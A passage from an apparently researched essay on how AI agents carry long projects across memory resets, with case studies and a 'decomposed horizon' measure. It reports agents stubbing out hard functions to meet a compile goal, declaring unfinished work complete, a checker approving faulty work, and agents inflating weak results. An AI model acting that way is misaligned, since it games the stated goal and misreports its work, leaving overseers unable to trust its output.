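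The method also depends on splitting the task into very small pieces. If each voter had to produce m moves in a row, one error would make the whole answer wrong, and by the paper's formula the cost would rise in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹. With p at 0.999 and the same lead, giving each voter 1,000 moves would multiply the cost by about 2.7, and giving each voter 10,000 would multiply it by about 22,000.

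Every prompt included the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the models didn't have to work it out. A short computer program could have produced the same moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test execution separately from insight.

The rest of the design depended on the known procedure. Each move had one right answer, so the software could compare votes exactly. The researchers knew those answers, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the number of votes before paying for the full run. The next worker could also learn everything that mattered about the past from the position of the 20 disks, however many moves had come before.

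A researcher choosing her next experiment has none of these advantages, and voting could make her choice worse. Suppose one instance in ten thinks of the right experiment and the other nine agree on a wrong one. If voting continued until one experiment led by three votes, it would pick the right one 0.14% of the time, compared with 10% for a single instance.

### Why cheap checks make mistakes tolerable

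Most software projects have no known list of correct steps, but many have tests that take little effort to run. In *Redwood Research's AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering), from spring 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt explains how agents use these tests. The agent first writes a set of tests or measurements, then changes the program, runs the tests and fixes whatever fails. It may get confused or choose badly along the way, but it can usually tell that something is wrong and try again. Different agents can write separate sets of tests, so that a mistake in one set doesn't ruin the project.

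Such work also needs little memory of the project. Someone replacing an old program with a new one can pick a failing test, look at what the old program does, and change the new one until the test passes. The other tests show whether the change broke anything. Whoever takes over can start with the next failing test.

Greenblatt tried this on two large software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of that work. They set poor priorities, stopped too early and wrote low-quality code, but none of this was catastrophic because they could keep improving the program.

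He gave a similar system the AI research task of improving something that experts had already optimized well. It made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. The agents had trouble finding good ideas, choosing which to pursue and judging how long to spend on each, so they mostly made small adjustments. They also spent a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.

These are one person's estimates, made with models from early 2026, and he didn't disclose what the projects were. The explanation is still convincing, because an agent can learn from a test that its solution is bad without learning which idea would be better. If the solution needs a different design, small improvements to the current one may never lead there. Greenblatt says that algorithm-heavy software and programs that run on many computers at once, for example, are harder to build step by step.

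Expensive experiments cause a different problem, which is that errors stay hidden for longer. Return to the project with a 2% chance of error per day, and suppose that a perfect check is available. A failed check shows that something has gone wrong since the last one but not where, so the workers redo everything since then. The average labor needed for 250 days of sound work depends on how often they can afford the check:

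| Time between checks | Chance that the work passes | Average labor in days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 255 |
| 5 days | 90% | 277 |
| 25 days | 60% | 414 |
| 250 days | 0.6% | About 39,000 |

Real checks often show where the error is, as Nick Katz's questions did for Wiles's proof, so the last row is far too pessimistic for most research. But delaying a check wastes work even when the check catches every error.

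Spending more money can shorten the delay, but it can't produce a reliable test of whether a question is worth asking. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks*, an online essay, argues against treating all such tasks as one category. A commenter on the essay expects AI to automate tasks much sooner if they are merely expensive to check than if they are hard to verify in other ways.

Quick tests can also give false confidence, because they catch only the errors they check for. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined agents' attempts at 18 real tasks from two large software projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but the projects could not easily use, because it had inadequate tests, poor formatting or other quality problems. These agents date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. In a chain of episodes, though, every later worker would inherit any faults that the tests miss.

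*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tried to confirm Greenblatt's account statistically and found very little support. GPT-5.4 rated METR's tasks on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent could easily check its score. The author then tested whether four AI models did better than their horizon curves predicted on tasks with those properties. They did not clearly do better on tasks where checking was easy or no new ideas were needed. The only significant result in the expected direction was for tasks that agents could solve by combining known approaches, and it was barely significant on one of three measures. The author still believes the effect exists, and METR's tasks may be too similar to show it because they are all software tasks with automatic scoring.

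### Hints too slight to write down

A good enough check could find any error, but a weak hint can pass every check because nothing in the work is wrong. Steve Newman, a software engineer who cofounded the company behind Google Docs, makes this argument in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, published in *Second Thoughts*. When he finishes part of a large project, he has the code and a slightly better understanding of the problem. He may also have picked up a "little nudge" that eventually combines with 20 others and makes him rethink his whole approach. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, nobody can combine the nudges.

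Suppose a chemist's research program assumes that a catalyst drives a reaction, but there is a 1% chance that an impurity drives it instead. Over a year, 20 workers each notice something odd. One batch runs slightly warm, and another changes color a minute early. Each oddity is 1.5 times as likely if the impurity is responsible.

The odds that the program is wrong start at 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, each independent oddity multiplies them by 1.5, so after n oddities they are 1.5ⁿ to 99:

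| Oddities considered together | Chance that the impurity is responsible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

A worker who sees a single oddity has no good reason to mention it, since it raises the chance that the program is on the wrong track only from 1% to 1.5%. Someone who remembered all 20 oddities should be nearly certain that it is. Longer episodes would help. A worker who stayed long enough to see five would reach 7%, which might be worth a line in the notes, and her successor could start from that estimate.

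If the workers kept a running tally for the impurity hypothesis, they would not need to describe the oddities. KEKADA, the program that rediscovered the urea cycle, kept tallies of this kind. But the workers can't start a tally until somebody thinks of the hypothesis. If nobody suspects the impurity until the twentieth oddity, the first 19 are useful only if they are still in the record.

Hints are often weaker evidence than this example suggests. If one faulty thermometer caused all 20, they count as roughly one piece of evidence, and the chance is still about 1.5%. A file containing only oddities would exaggerate the case for changing course. If the workers had also seen ten results that each favored the catalyst as strongly as an oddity favored the impurity, the odds would rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰ rather than 1.5²⁰, and the chance would be 37%.

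Newman's own projects provide only limited support for his argument. He and two friends built the first version of what became Google Docs in four months, and could keep the whole system in their heads. He later spent years at Scalyr, where engineers worked for a decade on software for analyzing computer logs. There he learned to read a report of the past month's problems and find a single change that would prevent a whole class of them. That took experience, but the hints were already written down in the report.

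The biggest change of direction he describes at Scalyr came after the company suddenly lost its largest customer and had trouble finding new ones. Those signals were obvious, and the team then discussed them for months. He doesn't describe a case where 20 weak hints overturned a plan. Such a case would be hard to document, because people rarely record slight impressions and may misremember them later. Weak hints could plausibly add up this way, but nobody knows how often research depends on it.

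### Rereading the full logs

The obvious remedy is to keep everything and have later instances reread it. This should work better for language models than for people. An agent's log contains the temperature of the warm batch even if the agent never remarked on it, along with the ordinary results needed for comparison. A later instance that suspects an impurity can quickly search the old logs for warm batches, even if the first instance never considered the question. The logs will still lack anything that no instrument measured and no agent wrote down.

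Finding a pattern that nobody suspects takes much more reading. If each of the 250 episodes leaves a log of 200,000 tokens, the logs total 50 million tokens, enough to fill 50 context windows of a million tokens each. One instance can read four logs and still have room to think. If the 20 oddities are in 20 different logs, it will see at most four of them, and seeing four would raise its estimate of the chance that the program is wrong to only about 5%.

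A two-stage search gets around this limit. In the first stage, separate instances each read a few logs and list everything even slightly odd, along with how often the ordinary result occurred. If the list for each episode takes 1,000 tokens, all 250 lists fit into a quarter of one window, so a single instance can then look for patterns across the whole year. Reading every log once takes 50 million tokens. Rereading all the logs so far after every 25 episodes would take 5 + 10 + … + 50 = 275 million tokens.

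Reusing the old lists would take much less work than rereading the full logs, but the lists include only what their makers considered odd at the time. A detail that seemed normal in March would still be missing from the list in November, just as it might be missing from a summary. The full logs would still contain it, but someone would have to reread them completely to find it.

Long lists also produce false patterns. With 20 entries per episode, the final reader would have 5,000 oddities to choose from and could probably find 20 that fit almost any story. The 1% starting chance was for a hypothesis that somebody already took seriously. If the reader invents a hypothesis to fit the list, its starting chance might be 1 in 100,000, and the same 20 oddities would raise it to only about 3%. That may still justify a cheap experiment, but not abandoning the program.

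Rereading the logs can bring back old errors as well as old hints. The result from Sinha and colleagues suggests that seeing its predecessors' mistakes may lead a model to make more mistakes itself. The two-stage search reduces this risk because the instance that continues the research sees only the findings, not the logs.

A direct test would be to plant weak clues in separate episodes and compare agents that reread the logs with agents that have only notes. The closest evidence comes from the continual-learning benchmark by Asawa and colleagues. Keeping the whole history helped agents more than notes did, but agents with the whole history still didn't find the pattern in the disease studies.

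## How AI agents carry long projects through memory resets

AI agents already work on projects far too long to fit in their context windows, and some of the people who run them have described how. Most of these people work for companies that sell the agents, so their estimates of the time saved may be too high. Their accounts of what went wrong are probably more reliable, since they had little reason to invent failures.

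### One working cycle

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a project in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts statistical properties of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Cosmologists already rely on a solver called CLASS, but Mishra-Sharma, who ran the project as a researcher at Anthropic, wanted a version that also calculates how the predictions change with each input. This makes fitting a model of the universe to telescope data much faster.

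The setup he recommends works like this:

1. The agent reads its instructions and a progress file, and picks up the next task.
2. It writes or changes the code for that task.
3. It runs tests that compare its results with those of CLASS.
4. If everything that worked before still works, it saves the new version with git, a program that keeps a history of a project's files.
5. It notes in the progress file what it did, what failed and why.
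6. When it claims to have finished the whole project, the software asks whether it really has and sends it back to work. In his example this can happen up to 20 times.

In the same example, the computing cluster stops the job after 48 hours, and a new session has to start from the files. Each file deals with a particular problem:

| File | What it holds | Problem it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | Goals, plan, design decisions and rules, which the agent may revise | The agent needs the overall plan in view at all times |
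| CHANGELOG.md | Current status, finished tasks, failed approaches, accuracy so far, known limitations | Later sessions try the same dead ends again |
| Tests | Comparisons with CLASS | The agent can't tell whether it is making progress, or breaks something that worked |
| Git history | Every saved version | Work disappears if computing time runs out mid-session |

In one sample entry in the progress file, the agent tried a standard method for solving the equations, found the system "too stiff" for it, and switched to another. Because the entry explains why the first method failed, it avoids the problem that a note saying only "does not work" could have caused for a successor to Wiles.

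Anthropic's earlier setup, from November 2025, was stricter about choosing tasks. According to a summary from the AI Engineer Europe conference, one agent first turned a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. It also created a progress file, a git history and a script for starting the program. Later agents worked in small steps and recorded each one. The engineers had seen agents attempt everything at once and run out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no explanation. Other agents arrived later, saw how much was already there, and declared the project finished, a mistake that a list of failing features makes harder. The engineers stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it in that format.

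Mishra-Sharma's agent worked for a few days and produced a program that matched CLASS to within 1% on the main outputs. His target was 0.1%, about the difference between the two solvers that cosmologists normally use, and in some places the program was not accurate enough for professional work. He estimates that agents can compress months or even years of research work into days, based on the time other groups spent on similar solvers. Those solvers had only some of CLASS's features.

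He chose the goal and worked out the plan with Claude, and the agent then worked with little supervision. Some of its trouble came from a lack of expertise that even perfect notes from the day before would not have supplied. For a while it tested the solver at only one set of inputs and so missed many bugs, and it spent hours on others that a cosmologist would have spotted at once.

The solver project is still good evidence that work can be split across sessions even when each step depends on earlier ones. A small error in modeling the early universe shifts every later result, so Mishra-Sharma thought a single agent working through the steps in order would suit the job better than many agents. He contrasts it with an Anthropic project in which Claude built a C compiler over about 2,000 sessions, where many agents could work in parallel.

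### When a fresh start helps

Memory resets can help an agent as well as hinder it. *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by an engineer at Anthropic, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with a structured handover fixed this. Compaction did not, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history.

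The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, had largely lost the habit, so the engineer removed the resets and let it work in one continuous session, with compaction whenever the context window filled. The engineer still divided the job into sprints of one feature each, but dropped them with Opus 4.6, and the agent spent over two hours building a music program without them. The right episode length therefore depends partly on the quirks of a particular model, and advice about it can be out of date within months.

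The AI also divided the work in these projects. A planning agent expanded a one-sentence request for a tool for making video games into a plan for 16 features over ten sprints. The engineer told the agent to leave out technical detail, because a mistake in the plan would spread to everything built from it. Before each sprint, a building agent and a checking agent agreed in writing on the criteria for finished work, with 27 criteria for the third sprint.

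The checking agent was necessary because agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. At first, it found real faults but then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgments seemed reasonable, so even this check depended on someone who remembered its earlier mistakes.

The engineer compared the whole system with a single agent given the same request. The system produced a playable game, while the single agent's game did not respond to the controls. But the system cost more than 20 times as much, and the engineer compared only one pair of runs. The system also had a planner and a checker that the single agent lacked, so the comparison shows little about whether several short episodes are better than one long one.

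### Translating Bun into Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, catches many such mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic had bought Bun by then, and Sumner used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work.

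Sumner made the main decisions before the agents wrote any code. They would translate everything at once, and the result would follow the old program as closely as possible, even where a Rust programmer would have designed it differently. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide called PORTING.md. Other agents worked out how long each piece of stored data has to survive and recorded this in a second file, LIFETIMES.tsv. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

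The old program's files determined most of how the work was split. An average file had about 370 lines, and an agent could translate one using the original and the two guides. Up to 64 agents worked at a time, in about 50 automated workflows over the 11 days. None of the first full draft worked. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the software sorted by component and assigned to agents. The agents then worked through the failing tests in the same way. Each error message or failing test was a new assignment, as in Ryan Greenblatt's software projects.

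Lack of context was even useful in review. For every agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it. They saw the changes but none of the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that new code, which had compiled and looked plausible, released a block of memory while another part of the program was still using it.

Sumner himself was the worker who stayed with the project throughout. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output, and when something went wrong he changed the workflow rather than the code. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the project ran git commands that disrupted one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked them to make every component compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty stubs. Stubs had been harmless in the PFR formalization because everyone could see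 which proofs were missing. Here they let the agents meet the stated goal without doing the work, so someone who understood the goal's purpose had to object.

Bun's tests gave Sumner a reason to trust over a million lines of new code. Because the tests were written in TypeScript, they worked equally well on the old program and the new one. On Linux they made about 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that the new version passed every test on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

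The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which are features that used to work and then broke. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One looks more like a failed handover. An agent set a limit to 64 as a placeholder and left a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value, which could be as high as 2,048 in the original. No later phase did. The information was in the record, but no later worker had the job of looking for it. As a result, the number of file names Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

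The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The models read about 78 billion tokens and wrote 690 million, or roughly 113 tokens read for each one written. This ratio shows how much an agent can reread where a person would rely on memory. It does not measure the cost of restarting, because most of the tokens read were text the models had already processed, which is much cheaper to read again.

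Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Nobody can check that estimate, but outsiders can confirm that the result runs. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a well-known blog, found the Rust version of Bun inside a released copy of Claude Code in July. The case is strong evidence that a job of this kind can be split into very short pieces, but much weaker evidence about research, because the agents had a complete working example of what they were supposed to produce.

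### Mathematics problems that people had already cut out

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on questions from their own unpublished work. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages that only the contributors and a referee had seen. Four systems had 24 hours to solve all ten without help. About 30 experts graded the results without knowing which system had produced them.

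Of 39 solutions, the editors passed 17, rating 5 essentially flawless and 12 in need of minor revisions. Another 3 needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the remaining 19. On 7 of the 10 problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. The best system, ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on 6 of the 9 problems it answered, and a technical fault prevented it from answering the tenth. This is presumably why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credits the best model with "six or seven".

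The contributors also estimated, before the test, how hard their problems were. Six of them gave a time:

| Problem | Human time | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (topology) | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1 (computability) | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 (geometry) | Two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10 (operator algebras) | Two or three weeks, for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
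| 5 (random processes) | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 (lattices) | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

The time mathematicians needed to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Two systems gave essentially flawless proofs for Problem 6, which had taken two mathematicians months, but none made substantial progress on Problem 4, which had taken one mathematician the equivalent of a few full days.

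The months of human work are a misleading measure of the task the systems completed, though. The contributors of Problem 6 had been attacking a larger conjecture on and off since 2020, and they realized only in their second attempt that they could prove a stronger result than their first. The systems received the exact statement to prove, so they did not have to discover which statement was both true and useful.

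Each First Proof problem tests whether an AI can do one piece of a research program after a mathematician has identified that piece. Problem 4, for example, was the first of three new steps in an unpublished paper by Larry Guth of MIT, and several others belonged to papers in preparation. Abouzaid and colleagues think finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete way yet to test an AI on it.

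Forgetting was seldom a plausible cause of the systems' failures. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working from a single prompt per problem, averaged under 40 minutes on each of the nine problems with recorded times. The referees often found careful treatment of the routine steps but a vague sentence or a false citation at the hardest step. On Problem 4, ChatGPT cited one of Guth's earlier papers for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The paper contained no such theorem, and a longer memory of the attempt would have preserved the mistake.

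The test also allows a rough comparison between simple and elaborate runs. A UCLA team built software that called the same model as plain ChatGPT many times. It passed the same five problems as ChatGPT, but its run cost $4,799 and ChatGPT's cost $117. ProofCouncil, which also relied mainly on that model, spent $3,186 and passed two problems that ChatGPT failed. Extra calls can evidently help, but because both systems spent at least 27 times as much as ChatGPT, it's unclear how much of the gain came from organizing the work and how much from doing more of it. There seems to be no published experiment that compares one long run with many short ones on the same budget for a project this difficult.

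The results are also a lower limit on what AI could do at the time. The organizers had dropped two candidate problems after trial runs with other models, none of which had solved any of the remaining ten. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers also turned down offers to test AI companies' most advanced internal models, because they wanted to test only models the public could use.

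### Open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left much more for the agents to decide. The researchers took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions.

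The agents did all the engineering without human help. They also understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small datasets, some of them made up for the purpose, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward. Both finished with hours to spare and had spent less than half of the $3,000, although they could see their spending and had been told to use what was left. More time alone would therefore not have helped.

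The agents also received plenty of criticism. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to send their drafts to AI reviewers, and over dozens of rounds the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, although addressing the objections required a better experiment.

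This is the best evidence in any of these cases for a failure that memory would not fix, because the agents had the objections in front of them and still responded badly. Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem was probably not specific to one model or setup.

One of the failures does look like lost memory. Over time the agents stopped following explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be. Repeating the rules at the start of every episode might well fix this. A program that rejects papers over the page limit might too.

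Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that ordinary peer review has problems too. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are not near the borderline. The researchers also released what they could of the agents' work so that other experts could judge it.

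### Lost memory or poor judgment

Across these projects, some failures would probably have disappeared if every agent had remembered everything that happened before, and others would not:

| Failure | Would a complete memory of the project have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Repeating approaches that had already failed | Yes, and so does a good progress file |
| Leaving Bun's placeholder limit in place | Probably, though a search for unfinished work might have found it too |
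| Ignoring rules given at the start | Probably, if the agent kept attending to them |
| Replacing difficult functions with stubs | No, the agents had misread the aim |
| Missing bugs obvious to a cosmologist | No, the agent lacked the expertise |
| Inventing a theorem | No |
| Answering objections with caveats | No, the agent had just read the objections |

The memory failures have fairly simple remedies, several of which engineers found within months, and this fits the view that written records can connect short episodes. The other failures do the most damage in open-ended research, where people had decided the least in advance. Sumner decided what the new Bun should be, and an existing program and its tests determined nearly everything else. The First Proof contributors chose statements they knew to be provable or had already answered. But Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents only a question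 and let them decide what counted as a good answer.

The results are still compatible with the view that research depends on understanding built up over years. The researchers who rejected the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions, and had presumably learned from their own earlier papers what a convincing experiment looks like. An agent that could learn lasting lessons from each rejection might stop mistaking a weak negative result for a finding. The failures are therefore evidence that longer notes would not solve the problem, but they don't show whether continual learning would. Better training before the project starts might work just as well as continual learning.

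### OpenAI's research intern

AI companies report more success with research than Kirgis and colleagues found, but the companies' evidence is harder to examine. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model's capabilities and risks does not mention this contribution.

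In September, in a post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is about individual tasks within a research program. As in First Proof, people still set the research priorities and do at least some of the work of dividing the research into tasks.

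Even on much shorter tasks, the agents often needed help. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His interpretation and the company's announcement both rest on OpenAI's own measurements, so neither is independent evidence of how much research the agents can do.

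The share of tasks with interventions would be more informative if the reasons for them were also reported. Better records could remove much of the need for help if people mostly supplied facts that the agent had lost or never received, but even perfect notes would not reduce that need if people mostly told the agent that it was pursuing the wrong idea.

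## How long one AI instance must be able to work

The decomposed horizon is the shortest shift length at which a series of workers, each taking over from the last, could still finish a project. The idea took its present form in 2026, in a discussion under Ryan Greenblatt's post on easily checked software tasks.

### A relay with a limit on labor

In that Redwood Research post, Greenblatt estimated that public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, as long as the tasks needed few new ideas. A commenter replied that once an AI could use huge amounts of labor, it made more sense to measure how long each person would need to work on the task for an unlimited supply of people to solve it. The commenter guessed a few days or a week for the tasks Greenblatt described.

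Greenblatt thought this was reasonably likely, but he wanted to limit the team's total labor. In his version, an AI has a decomposed horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each leave after a week and who together use at most about 100 times the labor the task normally takes.

The limit rules out answers that would take absurdly long to carry out. For example, strangers working in one-minute shifts could eventually open Simon's silent ten-dial safe, but at one combination a second they would need more than a trillion years.

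Let W be the labor a project normally takes, L(T) the labor it takes when each worker leaves after T hours, and c the cap. The project's decomposed horizon is the smallest T for which

L(T) ≤ c·W

In the simplest restart model, every episode loses r hours to getting up to speed, so L(T) is W·T/(T − r) and the condition becomes

T ≥ r·c/(c − 1)

If each restart takes one hour, the horizon is one hour and 36 seconds with a cap of 100, two hours with a cap of 2, and 11 hours with a cap of 1.1. A horizon figure therefore means little without the cap used to calculate it.

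A cap of 100 times the human labor can be affordable because AI labor can be cheap. Greenblatt had in mind budgets of 1% to 100% of what people would cost. At 1% of the human price per hour, 100 times the labor costs the same as hiring a person. However, the cap doesn't limit calendar time. A 2,000-hour project could take 200,000 hours. A relay working around the clock, with one worker at a time, would need about 23 years to finish it, or under six months if the instances worked 50 times as fast as people.

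Greenblatt also pointed out a problem with using human relays as the standard. AI systems may soon be better than people at working in short shifts, because they can leave notes for one another and quickly understand a complicated situation from a clear written account. A project that people could relay only in week-long shifts might then go well in AI shifts that each do a day's worth of human work.

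### Older measures with similar names

Researchers had described AI abilities in lengths of time for years, but they were not all measuring the same thing. In her 2020 forecast of transformative AI, Ajeya Cotra used "horizon length" for the amount of experience a model needs in training before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. She used it to estimate the computation needed for training, which rose in proportion. If feedback took a year instead of a second, training would need about 30 million times as much computation. Her measure did not describe how long the finished model could keep working.

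In 2023 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed the term t-AGI for a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task, such as an hour for a one-hour AGI. One reader objected that experts can draw on years of preparation during that time. For example, the physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in a second, using intuitions he had built up over decades. The reader suggested comparing the system instead with people who start out knowing only what appears in several places on the internet.

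The relay is close to a setup in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, in which an algorithm has to solve a large task by making at most n calls to a human worker who has 15 minutes for each call. If n is 100, the worker has at most 25 hours in total. Ought fixed the shift length and looked for ways to combine the answers, while the decomposed horizon measures how short the shifts can be.

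| Measure | What the time refers to | What the person knows at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon length (Cotra) | Experience in training before feedback | No human comparison |
| t-AGI (Ngo) | How long an expert gets | Everything the expert has learned in a career |
| Time horizon | How long a skilled newcomer takes | The field, but not this task |
| Decomposed horizon | How long each worker stays | The field, plus whatever record earlier workers left |

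### METR's scores

METR's scores are the best available estimates of how much an AI can do in one go. METR gave the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* gives the figures for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview but gave only a lower bound for it.

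| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | None, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks |

The intervals are wide because METR has few long tasks. Cotra counts 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. The human times for long tasks are also less certain. Kwa and colleagues gave their human testers at most eight hours and counted only the times of those who succeeded, so METR has estimated the times for most of the longer tasks rather than measured them. The times would be longer if failed attempts counted as evidence that a task takes longer, and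 shorter if the testers were top engineers, such as those at AI companies.

A 50% horizon also overstates how long a task anyone could safely hand over. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. According to METR, some work is worth automating only above 98% reliability. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, but the suite in the original paper had about 170 in total.

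METR's hours measure how long a newcomer takes to do a task, so they include time spent finding out where things are, as a relay worker's hours do. But the relay worker has a harder start, because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while she has to continue from whatever state her predecessor left the work in.

### Three lengths that could count as enough

How long a worker must stay on a project depends on whether the goal is for the project to finish eventually, for it to finish at a reasonable cost, or for the worker to see that the whole project should change course. These three lengths of time can be very different, and it is easy to mistake an estimate of one for an estimate of another.

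The stall length is the most time a new worker ever needs to pick up the project where the last one left off. If workers stay no longer than that, they never finish the project. The affordable length is longer, and depends on what labor costs and how soon the result is needed. The redirection length is how long a worker would need to work on the program to realize that it is going in the wrong direction and choose a better aim.

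The table below shows the restart model's stall and affordable lengths for a one-year project of 2,000 hours. As before, a restart takes one hour at first. The rows vary how quickly that time grows, and the last three columns give total labor in hours for episodes of four hours, a day and a week.

| An hour added to the restart after every | Restart cost at the end | T = 4 hours | T = 8 hours | T = 40 hours |
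|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1 hour | 2,670 | 2,290 | 2,050 |
| 1,000 hours of progress | 3 hours | 4,390 | 2,690 | 2,110 |
| 500 hours | 5 hours | Stalls at 1,500 | 3,390 | 2,160 |
| 250 hours | 9 hours | Stalls at 750 | Stalls at 1,750 | 2,300 |
| 100 hours | 21 hours | Stalls at 300 | Stalls at 700 | 2,880 |
| 50 hours | 41 hours | Stalls at 150 | Stalls at 350 | Stalls at 1,950 |

If every 100 hours of progress add an hour of reading to each restart, only the week-long episodes are long enough to finish the program. An episode ten times as long can cope with reading that grows 13 times as fast, because restarting takes the first hour of every episode even with no added reading, and the longer episode has 13 times as much time left after that hour.

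The affordable episode length can be close to the stall length or far above it, depending on the price of labor. In the row where each 500 hours add an hour, episodes longer than five hours eventually finish the project, and a cap of 100 makes practically no difference. Keeping labor below twice the normal amount takes episodes of about 6.8 hours, and keeping it within 10% of normal takes about 34 hours. An employer paying human salaries would want people to stay for most of a working week, while someone with very cheap AI labor could make do with a working day.

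Nobody has measured how fast restart overhead grows in a long AI research project, so we can't tell which row of the table applies to real research.

The model also gives no redirection length, because it counts an hour of work on a hopeless approach as an hour of progress. A rough estimate can be made from the earlier example, in which 20 slight oddities over a year pointed to an impurity rather than a catalyst. Twelve oddities raise the chance of the impurity from 1% to 57%. If they turn up at an even rate and nobody records them, one worker has to stay for about seven months before the impurity looks more likely than not. But if complete logs exist, and a later instance searches them well and recognizes what they imply, a single episode may be enough.

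Not every worker has to be able to work that long. Someone has to decide the program's direction, but the others can follow it. Similarly, Cotra guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. The people who carry out the pieces could each stay for a week, but the planner would need two months unless the planning could be split among several people too.

A person can sometimes see that a project needs to change course without spending much time on it. Greenblatt found that his agents often made mistakes that were fairly obvious to someone who knew little about the project's current state, for example because the agents had lost sight of the larger aim. He expected large benefits from having a person spend 15 minutes a day giving them tips. If he is right, the agents made those mistakes because of poor judgment rather than too little time on the project.

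### Estimates from eight hours to a century of labor

The shortest estimate comes from a reader of another Redwood Research post, who weakly guessed that most tasks could be broken into eight-hour pieces. The reader argued that at some length T, a coordinating AI should be able to cut a project of any size into pieces of length T, and the system could then do far more than T hours of work. The reader also asked what it would look like for a person to step in and untangle a problem that is a week deep. That is a fair question about well-specified software, but for research, the attempt to repair Wiles's proof is one answer. It took a year, and the difficulty didn't separate into parts that other people could fix in a day.

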